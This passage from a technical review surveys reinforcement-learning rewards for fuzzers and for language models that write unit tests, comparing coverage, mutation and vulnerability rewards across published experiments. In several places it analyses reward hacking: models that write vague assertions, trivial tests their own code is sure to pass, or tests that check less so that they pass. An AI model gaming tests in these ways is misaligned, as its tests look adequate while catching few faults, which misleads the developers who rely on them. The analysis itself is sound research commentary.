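In *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*, Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh (2018) trained a small neural network to choose mutations for testing pdftotext, a program that extracts text from PDF files. At each step, the network's input, or state, was 32 bytes from a random position in a sample PDF. The action was a mutation, such as shuffling those bytes or inserting a string from other files. The reward was the number of basic blocks that pdftotext ran when it processed the mutated file.

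The network used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in a given state. The fuzzer usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one in case the estimates were wrong. After 1,000 steps, the trained fuzzer was collecting 7.75% more reward than one that chose its mutations at random.

When the researchers rewarded only blocks that no earlier input had run, the network did no better than random choice. They therefore rewarded every block an input ran, even if earlier inputs had run it. A fuzzer can score well on that reward by running the same blocks repeatedly, so the 7.75% does not show that training increased total code coverage. The study did not count bugs.

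Drozd and Wagner (2018), in *FuzzerGym*, had more success with a reward for new coverage only. Their network saw the whole input, up to 4,096 bytes, and chose one of libFuzzer's 13 mutations. Its reward was

reward at time *t* = lines covered by time *t* − lines covered by time *t* − 1

A network takes milliseconds to make a choice, while a test can take microseconds. So libFuzzer cycled through a list of the network's recent choices instead of waiting for new ones.

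Drozd and Wagner trained the network on the image library libjpeg for about eight hours in total, then compared it with ordinary libFuzzer on five programs. They ran each fuzzer 25 times on each program, for 24 hours per run, starting from an almost empty corpus.

| Program | Average lines, libFuzzer | Average lines, trained fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| libjpeg | 403 | 438 |
| libpng | 396 | 428 |
| BoringSSL | 813 | 811 |
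| RE2 | 2,115 | 2,182 |
| SQLite | 858 | 970 |

Two exceptional runs account for most of the gain on SQLite. Without them, the average would have been about 883. But libFuzzer did not match the trained fuzzer's best result on any program, even with extra runs. On libpng, the best of libFuzzer's 772 runs covered 564 lines, while the best of the trained fuzzer's 25 runs covered 582.

The reward for new coverage probably worked here because the fuzzer started with almost nothing, so there was plenty of new code to find. Böttinger and colleagues, by contrast, started from a 168-kilobyte PDF that already covered much of the program.

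The length of the training runs also affected what the network learned. On libjpeg, coverage usually stayed at about 327 lines until the fuzzer produced a valid image header, which took 60 to 90 million tests. Drozd and Wagner found that networks trained on shorter runs learned to cover the easy lines quickly but never learned to get past that point.

In *Reinforcement Learning-based Hierarchical Seed Scheduling for Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Wang, Song and Yin applied learning to a different decision, the choice of which input to mutate next. They treated it as a bandit problem, which has no state to observe and is named after a gambler who has to work out which of several slot machines pays best. The fuzzer keeps a running score for each group of similar inputs and balances choosing groups that have scored well against choosing groups it has rarely tried.

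They first considered counting new coverage as the reward, but found that it soon fell to nearly zero for every input, so the scores could no longer separate good inputs from bad ones. They replaced it with a reward for rarity:

reward = 1 / (number of inputs so far that have reached the rarest feature reached in this round)

A feature here is a function, an edge, or a particular distance between two values that the program compares. If a round reaches an edge that only 20 inputs have reached, the reward is 1/20, even though the edge is not new.

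Wang and colleagues tested the fuzzer on 180 programs with planted vulnerabilities, written for a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In two hours the fuzzer crashed 77 programs on average, compared with 64 for AFL. A version with the same fine-grained features but an older method of choosing inputs crashed 62, so the improvement came from the new method. The experiment did not test the rarity reward separately from the rest of that method.

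Another of their experiments shows that the same fuzzer can cover more code without crashing more programs. They varied a setting that controls how strongly the fuzzer favours inputs it has rarely tried. With the setting at 0.014, the fuzzer covered an average of 667 edges and crashed 75 programs. With the setting at zero, it covered 776 edges and crashed 74.

### A language model that mutates JavaScript

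Random mutation works badly on JavaScript engines, the parts of web browsers that run scripts, because most random changes make a script invalid. A language model trained on code can instead hide a few of a script's tokens (its words and symbols) and fill the gaps with plausible ones.

Eom, Jeong and Kwon (2024), in *CovRL*, began by replacing the mutation step of an AFL-based fuzzer with existing models, without further training. They measured coverage of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, after five hours.

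| Mutation method | Scripts with errors | Edges covered, compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 89% | – |
| InCoder, filling gaps | 49% | −12% |
| StarCoder, filling gaps | 83% | +4% |
| StarCoder, prompted to rewrite the script | 83% | −17% |
| CodeT5+, filling gaps | 63% | +5% |

All four language-model methods made fewer errors than random mutation, but two of them covered much less code. InCoder made the fewest errors but covered 12% less code than random mutation. Eom and colleagues suspect that the models tend to write common code, which is valid but runs the same parts of the engine each time. All four methods beat random mutation on JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari, but three did worse than random mutation on JerryScript, an engine for small devices.

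CovRL-Fuzz trains CodeT5+, a model with 220 million parameters, during fuzzing. It stops about every two and a half hours to update the model, which takes ten minutes.

### Two formulas for rewarding coverage

According to Eom and colleagues, earlier fuzzers trained by reinforcement learning typically used this reward:

reward = edges covered by this input / edges covered by all inputs so far

This reward does not distinguish old coverage from new. Suppose a fuzzer has covered 50,000 edges. Script 1 runs 20,000 edges, none of them new, and gets a reward of 20,000/50,000 = 0.40. Script 2 runs 5,000 edges, of which 100 are new, and gets 5,000/50,100 = 0.10. A model trained on this reward will learn to write more scripts like the first one.

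CovRL calculates its reward in four steps.

1. A script with a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, gets −1.0. A script with a semantic error, such as using a variable that does not exist, gets −0.5.
2. For any other script, the fuzzer lists the edges it ran and counts each once, so repeating a statement earns nothing extra.
3. Each edge gets a weight of ln(*N*/(1 + *d*))/√*M*. Here *d* is the number of saved inputs that have reached the edge, *N* is the number of edges found so far, and *M* is the size of the coverage table. The formula comes from document search, where rare words say more about a document than common ones.
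4. The fuzzer adds up the weights to get a total *S*. It takes the logarithm of *S* and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, which simplifies to *S*/(1 + *S*). A valid script never gets less than 0.5.

After each round of training, the fuzzer updates the weights but keeps 60% of their old values so that the reward does not change abruptly. This momentum raised coverage of V8 by 3.7% compared with using only the latest weights. The model update also includes a KL penalty based on how much the model's predictions differ from those of its previous version. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation and keep the model good at filling gaps.

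The two example scripts show how much depends on the definition of *N*. Suppose the corpus has 5,000 inputs, almost all of which have run every old edge, and the coverage table has 131,072 slots, the size CovRL uses for large programs.

| Reward | Script 1 (20,000 old edges) | Script 2 (4,900 old, 100 new) |
|---|---|---|
| Older formula | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| CovRL, *N* = edges found so far | 0.99 | 0.97 |
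| CovRL, *N* = inputs in the corpus | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The second row uses the paper's definition. A new edge has almost five times the weight of an old one, but Script 1 has so many old edges that it still scores slightly higher. The third row follows the usual practice in document search, where *N* is the number of documents. Edges that nearly every input has run then have almost no weight, so Script 2 scores higher.

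CovRL would also filter out Script 1, because the published algorithm adds a script to the training data only if it reached new coverage. The reward then ranks only those scripts, so the credit it gives for old edges does less harm.

### How much the reward formula changed coverage

Eom and colleagues compared the two formulas by training the same model with each. They also tested a reward of 1 for new coverage and 0 otherwise, and ordinary training on JavaScript files with no reward. The table shows the number of edges covered, averaged over five runs of five hours each.

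| Training | V8 | JavaScriptCore | ChakraCore | JerryScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript files only | 61,947 | 43,959 | 95,334 | 18,688 |
| 1 for new coverage, else 0 | 57,735 | 49,083 | 94,145 | 18,629 |
| Older formula | 61,331 | 43,369 | 94,785 | 18,584 |
| CovRL | 74,574 | 58,340 | 98,221 | 19,855 |

Training with the older formula did slightly worse than ordinary training on all four engines. Training with CovRL's formula covered 22% more edges than training with the older one on V8 and 35% more on JavaScriptCore, but only 4% more on ChakraCore and 7% more on JerryScript. This is good evidence that the choice of coverage reward can matter a lot.

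The measured difference on ChakraCore may be smaller than the real one, because the fuzzer counts edges in a table like AFL's, where different edges can share a slot. CovRL filled about three quarters of the slots, so roughly three out of four further edges would have landed in a used slot and not been counted.

It is less clear that weighting edges by rarity caused the gains. CovRL's formula also gives every valid script a reward of at least 0.5, which is at least 1.0 more than a script with a semantic error gets. Under the older formula, the two example scripts get only 0.6 and 0.9 more than a script with a semantic error. CovRL may therefore have worked partly by pushing the model harder towards valid code. On V8, 62% of CovRL's scripts had errors, compared with 74% under the older formula. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the minimum of 0.5 and remove the rarity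 weights.

The filter may also explain why the simple reward for new coverage did poorly. If that version trained only on scripts that had reached new coverage, every valid script got the same reward of 1, and the model could learn only to avoid errors.

Fewer errors did not always mean more coverage, either. When the researchers trained for two passes over the data in each round instead of one, the error rate on V8 fell from 62% to 59%, but coverage fell by 6%. They attribute this to overfitting, which makes the model's scripts less varied.

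### What CovRL-Fuzz found

In 24-hour campaigns repeated five times, CovRL-Fuzz covered more code than five other JavaScript fuzzers on all four engines. It beat the next-best fuzzer by 69% on V8, 36% on JerryScript, 14% on JavaScriptCore and 8% on ChakraCore. It also found 13 distinct bugs, while the others found between none and four.

Among the other fuzzers, coverage was a poor predictor of bugs found. Montage, which uses an older kind of language model, had the second-highest coverage on both JavaScriptCore and ChakraCore but found no bugs. A fuzzer that swaps tokens at random covered less code on both engines but found four bugs across the whole experiment. These counts are too small to rank the tools reliably. COMFORT, one of the fuzzers, also ran without comparing the behaviour of different engines, which is one of the ways it detects bugs.

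In a longer test, CovRL-Fuzz ran for a week on each of eight engines and found 48 bugs, of which 39 were previously unknown.

| Engine | Bugs found | Previously unknown |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | 2 | 0 |
| JavaScriptCore | 3 | 0 |
| ChakraCore | 8 | 6 |
| JerryScript | 14 | 12 |
| escargot | 14 | 14 |
| Five bugs or fewer each: Jsish, Espruino, QuickJS | 7 | 7 |

CovRL-Fuzz had its largest coverage lead on V8 but found no new bugs there. Most of the new bugs were in JerryScript and escargot, which are much smaller engines. V8 probably yielded none because Google and others have tested it so heavily that its remaining bugs are very hard to trigger. The same gain in coverage therefore leads to different numbers of bugs in different programs, but a model trained on many programs would get the same reward for it in each.

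The 39 new bugs are strong evidence that the whole tool works, but they only weakly support its choice of reward. Eom and colleagues compared reward formulas without counting bugs, so nobody knows how many the same model would have found with the older reward or with none.

There is also general reason to be cautious about results that come only from a tool's own developers. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) re-tested fuzzers that train a neural network to predict which branches an input will cover and use it to decide which bytes to change. The original claims of better performance did not hold up, and ordinary coverage-guided fuzzers almost always did better. The neural fuzzers do not use reinforcement learning, so the result does not refute CovRL, but they had also looked impressive in their developers' own experiments.

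In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation of Fuzzing Research*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce the claims of eight. They found that many papers neglected statistical tests and that some researchers had obtained CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for bugs of doubtful importance. CovRL-Fuzz's bugs led to 11 CVEs, ten of them for JerryScript. A CVE is useful evidence that a bug exists, but the number of CVEs is a poor measure of how much a fuzzer has improved security.

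### Rewarding vulnerabilities as well as coverage

*Effectively Generating Vulnerable Transaction Sequences in Smart Contracts with Reinforcement Learning-guided Fuzzing* (Su, Dai and colleagues, 2022) compares rewards by how many vulnerabilities the fuzzer found with each. The fuzzer, RLF, tests smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Users call a contract's functions by sending transactions, and each transaction can change what the next one does.

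One of their examples is a contract that collects money for a project. Anyone can steal the money, but only by making the right calls in the right order:

1. Investors pay in enough to reach the target.
2. The attacker calls a function that changes the contract's owner, which fails to check who is calling it.
3. The attacker marks the fundraising as successful.
4. The attacker withdraws everything as the new owner.

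A coverage-guided fuzzer can run all of these functions separately without ever finding the theft. Su and colleagues also note that most functions in a contract are harmless. If a contract has a vulnerable function of 10 lines and a safe one of 90, a fuzzer rewarded for coverage can earn more by covering the safe one. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Fuzzing with Continuous Reflection for Smart Contracts Vulnerability Detection* (2025) adds that fuzzers which plan sequences by analysing how functions share data tend to reproduce normal use instead of attacks.

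RLF's state describes the contract's coverage so far, the calls already made and the last function called. Its action is to choose one of five groups of functions, such as those that can send money, and it then calls a random function from that group. The reward is

reward = 0.7 × *V* + 0.3 × *C*

where *V* is 1 if a detector reports a vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and *C* is the average block coverage across the groups. A call that exposes a vulnerability when coverage is 50% earns 0.85, while one that exposes nothing earns 0.15. Even full coverage is worth only 0.3 without a vulnerability.

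The researchers trained RLF on half of a set of 85 vulnerable contracts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They did this with the combined reward, a reward for vulnerabilities alone and a reward for coverage alone, keeping the rest of the tool the same.

| Reward | Vulnerabilities that leak money (of 83) | Vulnerabilities that let an attacker destroy the contract (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
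| Coverage only | 63 | 40 |
| Vulnerabilities only | 68 | 40 |
| Both | 76 | 41 |

The totals of 83 and 41 include only vulnerabilities that at least one version found, so every version would score lower against the full list.

Rewarding the fuzzer for both coverage and vulnerabilities worked best. Almost all of the difference was in vulnerabilities that leak money, which usually need longer sequences of calls. Su and colleagues explain that a fuzzer rewarded only for vulnerabilities can get stuck calling a single vulnerable function. Adding a coverage reward encourages it to call other functions, and so to discover attacks that need several.

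This is the most direct evidence in these experiments about what coverage contributes to a reward for finding bugs. Coverage alone was a fairly good reward: the fuzzer trained on it found 83% as many money-leaking vulnerabilities as the one trained on the combined reward. But the researchers report only one result for each reward and don't report how much results vary between training runs. The gap of five vulnerabilities between the coverage-only and vulnerability-only rewards could easily be due to chance, though the gap of 13 between the coverage-only and combined rewards is more convincing.

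The training contracts were also unusually rich in vulnerabilities, so the model received the vulnerability reward often. Su and colleagues say that real contracts contain too few vulnerabilities to train on, so they trained on the same 85 contracts before testing RLF on 1,206 real ones. In that test, RLF had a small lead over ILF, a learned fuzzer that aims for coverage. RLF found 20 vulnerabilities that leak money and 47 that let an attacker destroy the contract, while ILF found 15 and 45. *Are We There Yet?* (2024), a study of smart contract fuzzers, warns that learned fuzzers can give inconsistent results because they generalise poorly to contracts they have not seen.

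SmarTest, which solves for the inputs that satisfy a program's conditions instead of guessing them, found 46 of the money-leaking vulnerabilities in the real contracts. Most of those that RLF missed required an exact value, such as 1 in a field with 2²⁵⁶ possible values. RLF learns which function to call but fills in the arguments at random, so no reward could have taught it to choose those values.

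## Experiments that train language models to write unit tests

A language model that writes unit tests has to supply the expected results as well as the inputs. A reward for coverage alone does not depend on whether those results are right.

Most of these experiments assume that the program under test is correct. A test counts as valid if it passes on that program, and invalid tests earn little or no reward. On the faulty ticket function, a test that expects a non-member aged 65 to pay 10 would be invalid, and one that expects 20 would be valid. The models therefore learn to write tests that record a program's current behavior and fail if another version behaves differently. To see how many faults such tests catch, researchers run them on mutants or on wrong solutions to the same programming problem.

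### Rewarding total coverage

The simplest reward is the share of the program that a test runs. *PyTester* (2024) trained a model to write tests from a text description. Its reward combined whether the test was valid Python, whether it ran correctly on the reference code, and what percentage of that code's lines it covered.

TestCTRL, a test generator that Zhang, Hu and Xia presented in 2026, uses predicted line coverage as its training reward instead of measured coverage. A second language model, CodeGPT, makes the prediction from the method and the test. Before training with this reward, the generator, CodeLlama 7B, learns from examples that give a method's purpose, some possible inputs and then the test. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults, TestCTRL covered more lines and branches than earlier methods and improved bug detection.

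The developers of TestDecision, a rival tool, later retrained TestCTRL on a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and tested it on Python functions. Branch coverage rose from 43.2% to 56.0%, but line coverage fell from 51.4% to 43.1%, and the mutation score rose only slightly, from 33.8% to 35.3%. The share of tests that ran without error fell from 17% to 12%. This may be because CodeGPT predicts high coverage for some tests that would crash. TestDecision's developers may also have tuned TestCTRL less carefully than its own developers would have.

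*CovR* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to hardware. It trains a model to write testbenches, programs that feed signals to a simulated chip design. The model receives a small reward for the right format, a larger one for a testbench that compiles and runs, and the largest for average coverage.

A reward for total coverage counts old coverage as well as new, so a model can get a high reward for five nearly identical tests. The older fuzzing formula that CovRL replaced also counted both.

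### Rewarding newly covered lines

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TestDecision*, reward each test only for what it adds. Their model writes a suite one test at a time, and before each test it sees the program with a comment on every line that is still uncovered. The reward is

reward = *V* × (lines covered after the test − lines covered before) / (lines not covered before)

where *V* is 1 if the test runs and passes and 0 if not. The ticket function has six executable lines, and a test with a non-member aged 30 covers four of them. A second test with a member aged 30 would add line 7 and earn 1/2. A member aged 70 would add both missing lines and earn 1. A non-member aged 65 would earn 0, whatever price the test expects.

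The researchers justify adding tests one by one with a classic result about greedy choices. Suppose the best possible suite has *K* tests. Whatever the current suite still misses of that suite's coverage, at least one of the *K* tests must cover 1/*K* of the gap. Adding the test with the largest gain therefore closes at least 1/*K* of the gap each time, and after *K* tests the share left is at most

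(1 − 1/*K*)ᴷ

Greedy choice falls short of the best possible coverage by at most 33% for five tests, and this limit approaches 37% for large suites, so greedy choice guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. However, the guarantee applies only to coverage, not to faults, and it assumes that the generator finds the best possible test at every step, which no model does.

The experiment used UnLeakedTestBench (ULT), a set of 3,909 Python functions chosen because models are unlikely to have seen tests for them. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the functions, using GRPO with a group size of eight, and held out the rest. They also tested the model on LiveCodeBench, where a suite detects a wrong solution if at least one test passes on the correct solution and fails on the wrong one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with five tests per program.

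| Measure | ULT, untrained | ULT, trained | LiveCodeBench, untrained | LiveCodeBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 51.4% | 69.7% | 49.6% | 62.5% |
| Branch coverage | 43.2% | 65.9% | 50.5% | 63.5% |
| Mutation score | 33.8% | 57.1% | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Tests that run without error | 16.9% | 67.1% | 36.4% | 57.7% |
| Wrong solutions detected | – | – | 20.5% | 32.5% |

Training with a coverage reward improved fault detection on both mutants and wrong solutions. Part of the improvement on ULT came from the comments that mark uncovered lines. With those comments but no training, the model reached 59.3% line coverage and a mutation score of 41.2%, so training added about 10 points to line coverage and 16 to the mutation score.

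It is harder to say how much of this gain came from rewarding coverage. The share of tests that ran without error quadrupled on ULT, and a test that crashes immediately can't catch bugs. Rewarding tests only for running without error might have produced much of the same gain, but the researchers did not try this.

One of their comparisons suggests that coverage can miss important differences in how well tests detect bugs. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 had almost exactly the same coverage on ULT as the trained model, at 69.4% of lines and 65.7% of branches, so a coverage reward would score the two almost equally. But GPT-5.2's tests killed 66.0% of the mutants, nine percentage points more than the trained model's, even though they ran without error only slightly more often.

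### Set-up steps that add no coverage

Rewarding only the immediate gain in coverage can also discourage tests that make later gains possible. To test a web application, a model may have to work out how to create the application, configure it, and then register a page before any request reaches the main code. A test that gets the first step right may cover nothing new and receive no reward, even though later tests could build on it.

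Amayuelas, Laakom and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Explore*, call such sequences corridors. Their method, CovQValue, asks a language model for three different plans of three test scripts each. The same model then estimates how many new branches each plan will reach and how many more it will open up for later tests:

score = new branches now + 0.5 × branches opened up for later

A plan with estimates of 12 and 20 scores 22. A plan with estimates of 15 and 2 scores only 16, though it would earn more under a reward for immediate gain. CovQValue runs the highest-scoring plan, shows the model the updated coverage and repeats.

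The researchers compared CovQValue with a greedy method, which asks the model to pick the script most likely to cover new code. Each method ran 24 scripts per file. With Gemini 3 Flash, CovQValue reached an average of 72.4 branches on 93 modules from popular Python packages, while the greedy method reached 41.8. On the main module of Flask, a web framework, the greedy method stayed at 2 branches for all 24 scripts, while CovQValue reached 182.

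Looking ahead explains little of this difference. When the researchers removed the second term from the score, average coverage fell only from 71.1 to 68.6 branches. Asking for different kinds of plan mattered much more, raising coverage from 49.3 to 67.9 branches when added to a version that only showed the model its coverage so far. CovQValue also uses prompting without any training, and the study did not count bugs. The results are good evidence that greedy test writing gets stuck, but weak evidence that adding future coverage to a training reward would solve the problem.

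The greedy guarantee still holds in these cases, because a generator that could choose from all possible tests would write one long test that includes the whole set-up. A model can often write such a test for a single function, but for a large module it may first need to learn from several failed attempts.

### Rewarding newly killed mutants

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, replace new lines with new mutants. They start from CodeRM-8B, a model that other researchers had already trained to write tests, and train it with GRPO. Each test in a suite falls into one of three cases:

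- A test that fails on the reference program gets a penalty. Output that contains no usable tests gets a much larger one, −100.
- A test that passes but kills no new mutant gets −0.5 × *e*^(*t*/10), where *t* is its position in the suite. The penalty is 0.55 for the first test and 1.36 for the tenth.
- A test that passes and kills new mutants gets a reward that grows with their number, plus a small bonus for specific assertions, such as a check for an exact value.

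One of their examples is a function that checks whether rotating a list can sort it. The function tries every rotation, starting with one place, and a mutant skips that first rotation. CodeRM-8B's tests missed the mutant because their lists were already sorted or needed a longer rotation. The trained model wrote a test with the list [2, 1], which needs a rotation by exactly one place. CodeRM-8B's list [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] had already covered every line and branch that this test runs, so a reward for new coverage would have been zero.

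On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, training raised the share of mutants killed from 45.5% to 74.0%, while the average suite shrank from 7.6 tests to 6.1. The share rose less on two other sets, from 61.1% to 70.3% on MBPP+ and from 49.1% to 57.9% on DS-1000. When the researchers rewarded all killed mutants instead of only new ones, the share killed on HumanEval+ fell to 65.1%. When they removed the penalty for redundant tests, the share stayed high but the suites grew to 14.2 tests.

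Zhu and colleagues do not report coverage, and their only evidence apart from mutants killed is indirect. They used the generated tests to pick the best of several solutions that Llama 3 had written for each HumanEval+ problem. With ten solutions per problem, tests from the trained model led to a correct choice on 80 problems (48.8%), compared with 75 (45.7%) for tests from CodeRM-8B. With 20 solutions, the counts were 103 and 101. The large gain in mutants killed therefore brought only a small gain in catching a model's real mistakes, at least on these problems.

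### Small suites and credit for each test

Ockhamareto, named after Ockham's razor and the economist Vilfredo Pareto, also rewards mutants killed. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, wanted a model to write a whole suite in one go and to keep it short. The reward starts with a score for quality:

quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference program + 0.8 × mutation score

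A suite that fails to run gets 0. The model writes eight suites for each function, and a suite can earn a bonus if no other suite in the group beats it. One suite beats another if it has higher quality and no more tests, or the same quality and fewer tests. An eligible suite gets a bonus of 0.15, plus up to 0.15 more for being short. The table shows an invented group of four suites in which every test passes, assuming that the shortest eligible suite gets the full extra 0.15 and the longest gets none.

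| Suite | Tests | Mutants killed | Quality | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 | 60% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| C | 1 | 40% | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| D | 4 | 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Suite A beats both B and D. Suite C kills the fewest mutants but is also the shortest, so it earns the largest bonus and almost ties with A. Huang and colleagues write that a suite earns no bonus if it gives up quality to be shorter, but their formula allows such a suite to earn one.

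The second part of the method assigns credit to individual tests within a suite. Ordinary GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so a useless test in a good suite becomes more probable along with the useful ones. Ockhamareto counts how many mutants each test was the first to kill and compares that with the average for the suite. In the paper's example, three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, an average of 14. As shares of the mutants, the differences from the average are 0.26, −0.12 and −0.14. The method adds half of each difference to the advantage of every token in that test, so the adjustments are 0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. The software could match the tests to their tokens in about 68% of outputs and used ordinary GRPO for the rest.

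The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 10,500 Python functions. They compared the trained model with the untrained model, with GRPO using only the quality score, and with their own version of MIST-RL on the same model and data. Each cell in the table gives the mutation score followed by statement coverage, in percent. For CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the first figure is the share of incorrect human submissions that the tests rejected.

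| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 14.5 / 21.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 | 31.3 / 49.1 | 49.9 / 63.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1 / 54.1 | 69.2 / 53.5 | 74.5 / 58.9 | 81.6 / 59.8 |
| MBPP+ | 58.5 / 40.3 | 57.9 / 39.3 | 64.0 / 43.1 | 67.8 / 44.1 |
| CodeContests | 11.6 / 24.5 | 10.0 / 25.7 | 32.4 / 60.6 | 44.6 / 65.8 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6 / 18.6 | 13.6 / 22.9 | 18.4 / 17.1 | 23.1 / 23.2 |

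Ockhamareto had the highest figure in every row. On ULT it used an average of 2.6 tests per function, compared with 4.7 for MIST-RL. Removing either part of the method lowered the mutation score on ULT from 49.9% to about 40%. Larger models gained almost as much from the same training. The score for a 27-billion-parameter model rose from 30.5% to 61.0%.

Some of the lead comes from how the researchers counted tests. They scored only the first five tests in each suite, while the other three models usually wrote 12 to 16, so most of those models' tests did not count. For the main ULT figures, they also seem to have chosen the training checkpoint with the best mutation score on ULT itself, which probably inflates the result slightly.

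### Where coverage and mutation score part

Ockhamareto's reward does not include coverage, yet statement coverage on ULT rose from 21.6% to 63.1%. A test can kill a mutant only if it runs the mutated code, so a model trained to kill mutants also learns to cover code.

Mutation score and statement coverage usually moved together. In 11 of the table's 15 comparisons between a trained model and the untrained one, both rose or both fell. In the other four, neither changed by more than 4.3 points, so every larger improvement in one measure came with an improvement in the other.

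The clearest exception is GRPO on TestGenEval-Lite, which consists of code from large open-source projects such as Django. Statement coverage rose from 18.6% to 22.9%, while the mutation score fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. The reward consisted of mutation score and correctness, so the model was not gaming a coverage reward, but the result shows that a model's tests can reach more code while catching fewer faults. On the same benchmark, MIST-RL did the reverse, with a higher mutation score and lower coverage.

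The model trained with GRPO may have learned to write tests that check less, which is an easy way to make them pass. The share of its tests that passed on the reference program rose from 46.7% to 76.7%. Something similar happened on CodeContests, where its tests' coverage rose by 1.2 points and the share of wrong submissions they rejected fell by 1.6 points, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

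Test generators with similar coverage can also differ in quality, and the one with slightly higher coverage can be the worse one. When Huang and colleagues halved the weight on credit for individual tests, statement coverage on ULT was slightly higher (64.2% instead of 63.1%), but the mutation score was 4.5 points lower.

### Assertions that check nothing

Huang and colleagues left coverage out of the reward because they expected a model to exploit it with assertions like "f(x) is not None". Such a test runs the function, which counts toward coverage, but it accepts any output except None. They argued for this expectation but did not test it by training a model with a coverage reward, varying the weight on coverage or counting such assertions.

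Coverage rewards can nevertheless encourage weak assertions, as TestDecision's formula shows. Suppose a test would cover all the remaining lines, and the model has a 60% chance of predicting the function's exact result. Asserting the exact value earns 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.6. Asserting only that the result is not empty earns 1 every time. For the same coverage, making an assertion stricter can lower the reward but never raise it.

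A reward for killing mutants reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the exact assertion would kill half the mutants and the empty one a tenth, mainly those that make the function crash. For a suite of one test, Ockhamareto's quality score is then

exact assertion: 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.36

empty assertion: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The exact assertion now earns more reward, but only if the model's predictions are right more than 47% of the time. Before training, 27.6% of Qwen3.5-4B's tests on ULT passed on the reference program. A weak model could therefore learn to write vague assertions early in training, even when the reward is based mostly on mutants killed. MIST-RL's small bonus for specific assertions works against this.

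TestDecision's results suggest that a coverage reward does not always push models towards empty assertions. If it had done so here, the mutation score should have risen more slowly than coverage. On ULT it rose faster, and the ratio of mutation score to line coverage went from 0.66 to 0.82. However, more of the tests ran to the end after training, which may have hidden some weakening of the assertions, and TestDecision's developers did not examine the assertions separately. They also prompted the model to check the behaviour of the newly covered code.

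### The cost of running mutants

TestDecision does not use mutation score as a reward because it took 76.5 seconds on average to calculate. It uses valid assertions as a faster substitute for fault detection.

Huang and colleagues cut the time to score a suite from about 110 seconds to about one second by creating each function's mutants once, before training, and reusing them for every suite. Training takes 240 steps and scores 256 suites per step. On a single machine, that would take about 78 days at 110 seconds per suite, compared with 17 hours at one second. Running the tests still took about 60% of the training time, even with 128 of them running in parallel. The evaluation left out functions with more than 500 mutants. MIST-RL saves time by running each new test only on the mutants that earlier tests have not killed.

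*RM-RF* (2026) trains a small model to predict, without running anything, whether a suite will compile and run after a test is added, whether the test will raise coverage, and whether it will kill more mutants. Quick predictions could make mutation rewards practical for programs that are slow to build. But a predictor makes mistakes, and training would favour tests that it overrates, as may have happened when TestDecision's developers retrained TestCTRL.

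### Rewarding tests that expose wrong programs

Mutants are artificial, so they may not represent real faults well. Three other methods, including CURE and UTRL, train on wrong programs written by a language model. As *RM-RF* describes it, CURE trains one model to write solutions and another to write tests, and each learns from the other's results without a correct solution to compare with. UTRL also trains two models against each other, rewarding the test writer for detecting faults in the other model's code and the code writer for passing the tests. According to *RM-RF*, a small Qwen model trained with UTRL wrote better tests than one trained to imitate examples, and outperformed GPT-4.1.

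*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models with opposite rewards, one to write code and one to write tests. The paper explains that a single model doing both, if it can see its own code while testing it, can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests that the code is sure to pass. Earlier methods avoided this by hiding the code from the test writer, but then the tests can't target particular mistakes. With separate models and opposite rewards, the test writer can read the code and has no incentive to write tests that are easy to pass.

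Code-A1 checks each test against a correct solution and keeps a record of the tests that earlier code failed. The test writer's reward is

reward = 0.5 × share of valid tests + 0.5 × difficulty

difficulty = (pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1) / 2

If a solution passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, the difficulty is 0.7. If all the new tests are also valid, the reward is 0.85. When there are no old tests, the difficulty is the share of new tests that the solution fails.

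This reward would favour the test that exposes the fault in the ticket function. Suppose the code writer produces the faulty version and the correct solution uses ">=". A test that expects a price of 10 for a non-member aged 65 would pass on the correct solution and fail on the faulty one, so the test writer would get a higher reward for it than for a test of a member aged 70. The reward does not depend on how much code either test covers.

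The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 difficult programming questions and tested them on a tenth of ULT. For comparison, they trained a single model to do both jobs with the code hidden, a setup they call self-play. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct tests, followed by the mutation score, both in percent.

| Parameters | Untrained | Self-play | Code-A1 |
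|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.3 / 22.3 | 23.4 / 28.9 | 27.1 / 26.4 |
| 3 billion | 20.9 / 42.6 | 29.6 / 50.9 | 30.9 / 49.6 |
| 7 billion | 28.7 / 51.3 | 35.1 / 55.6 | 37.2 / 53.1 |

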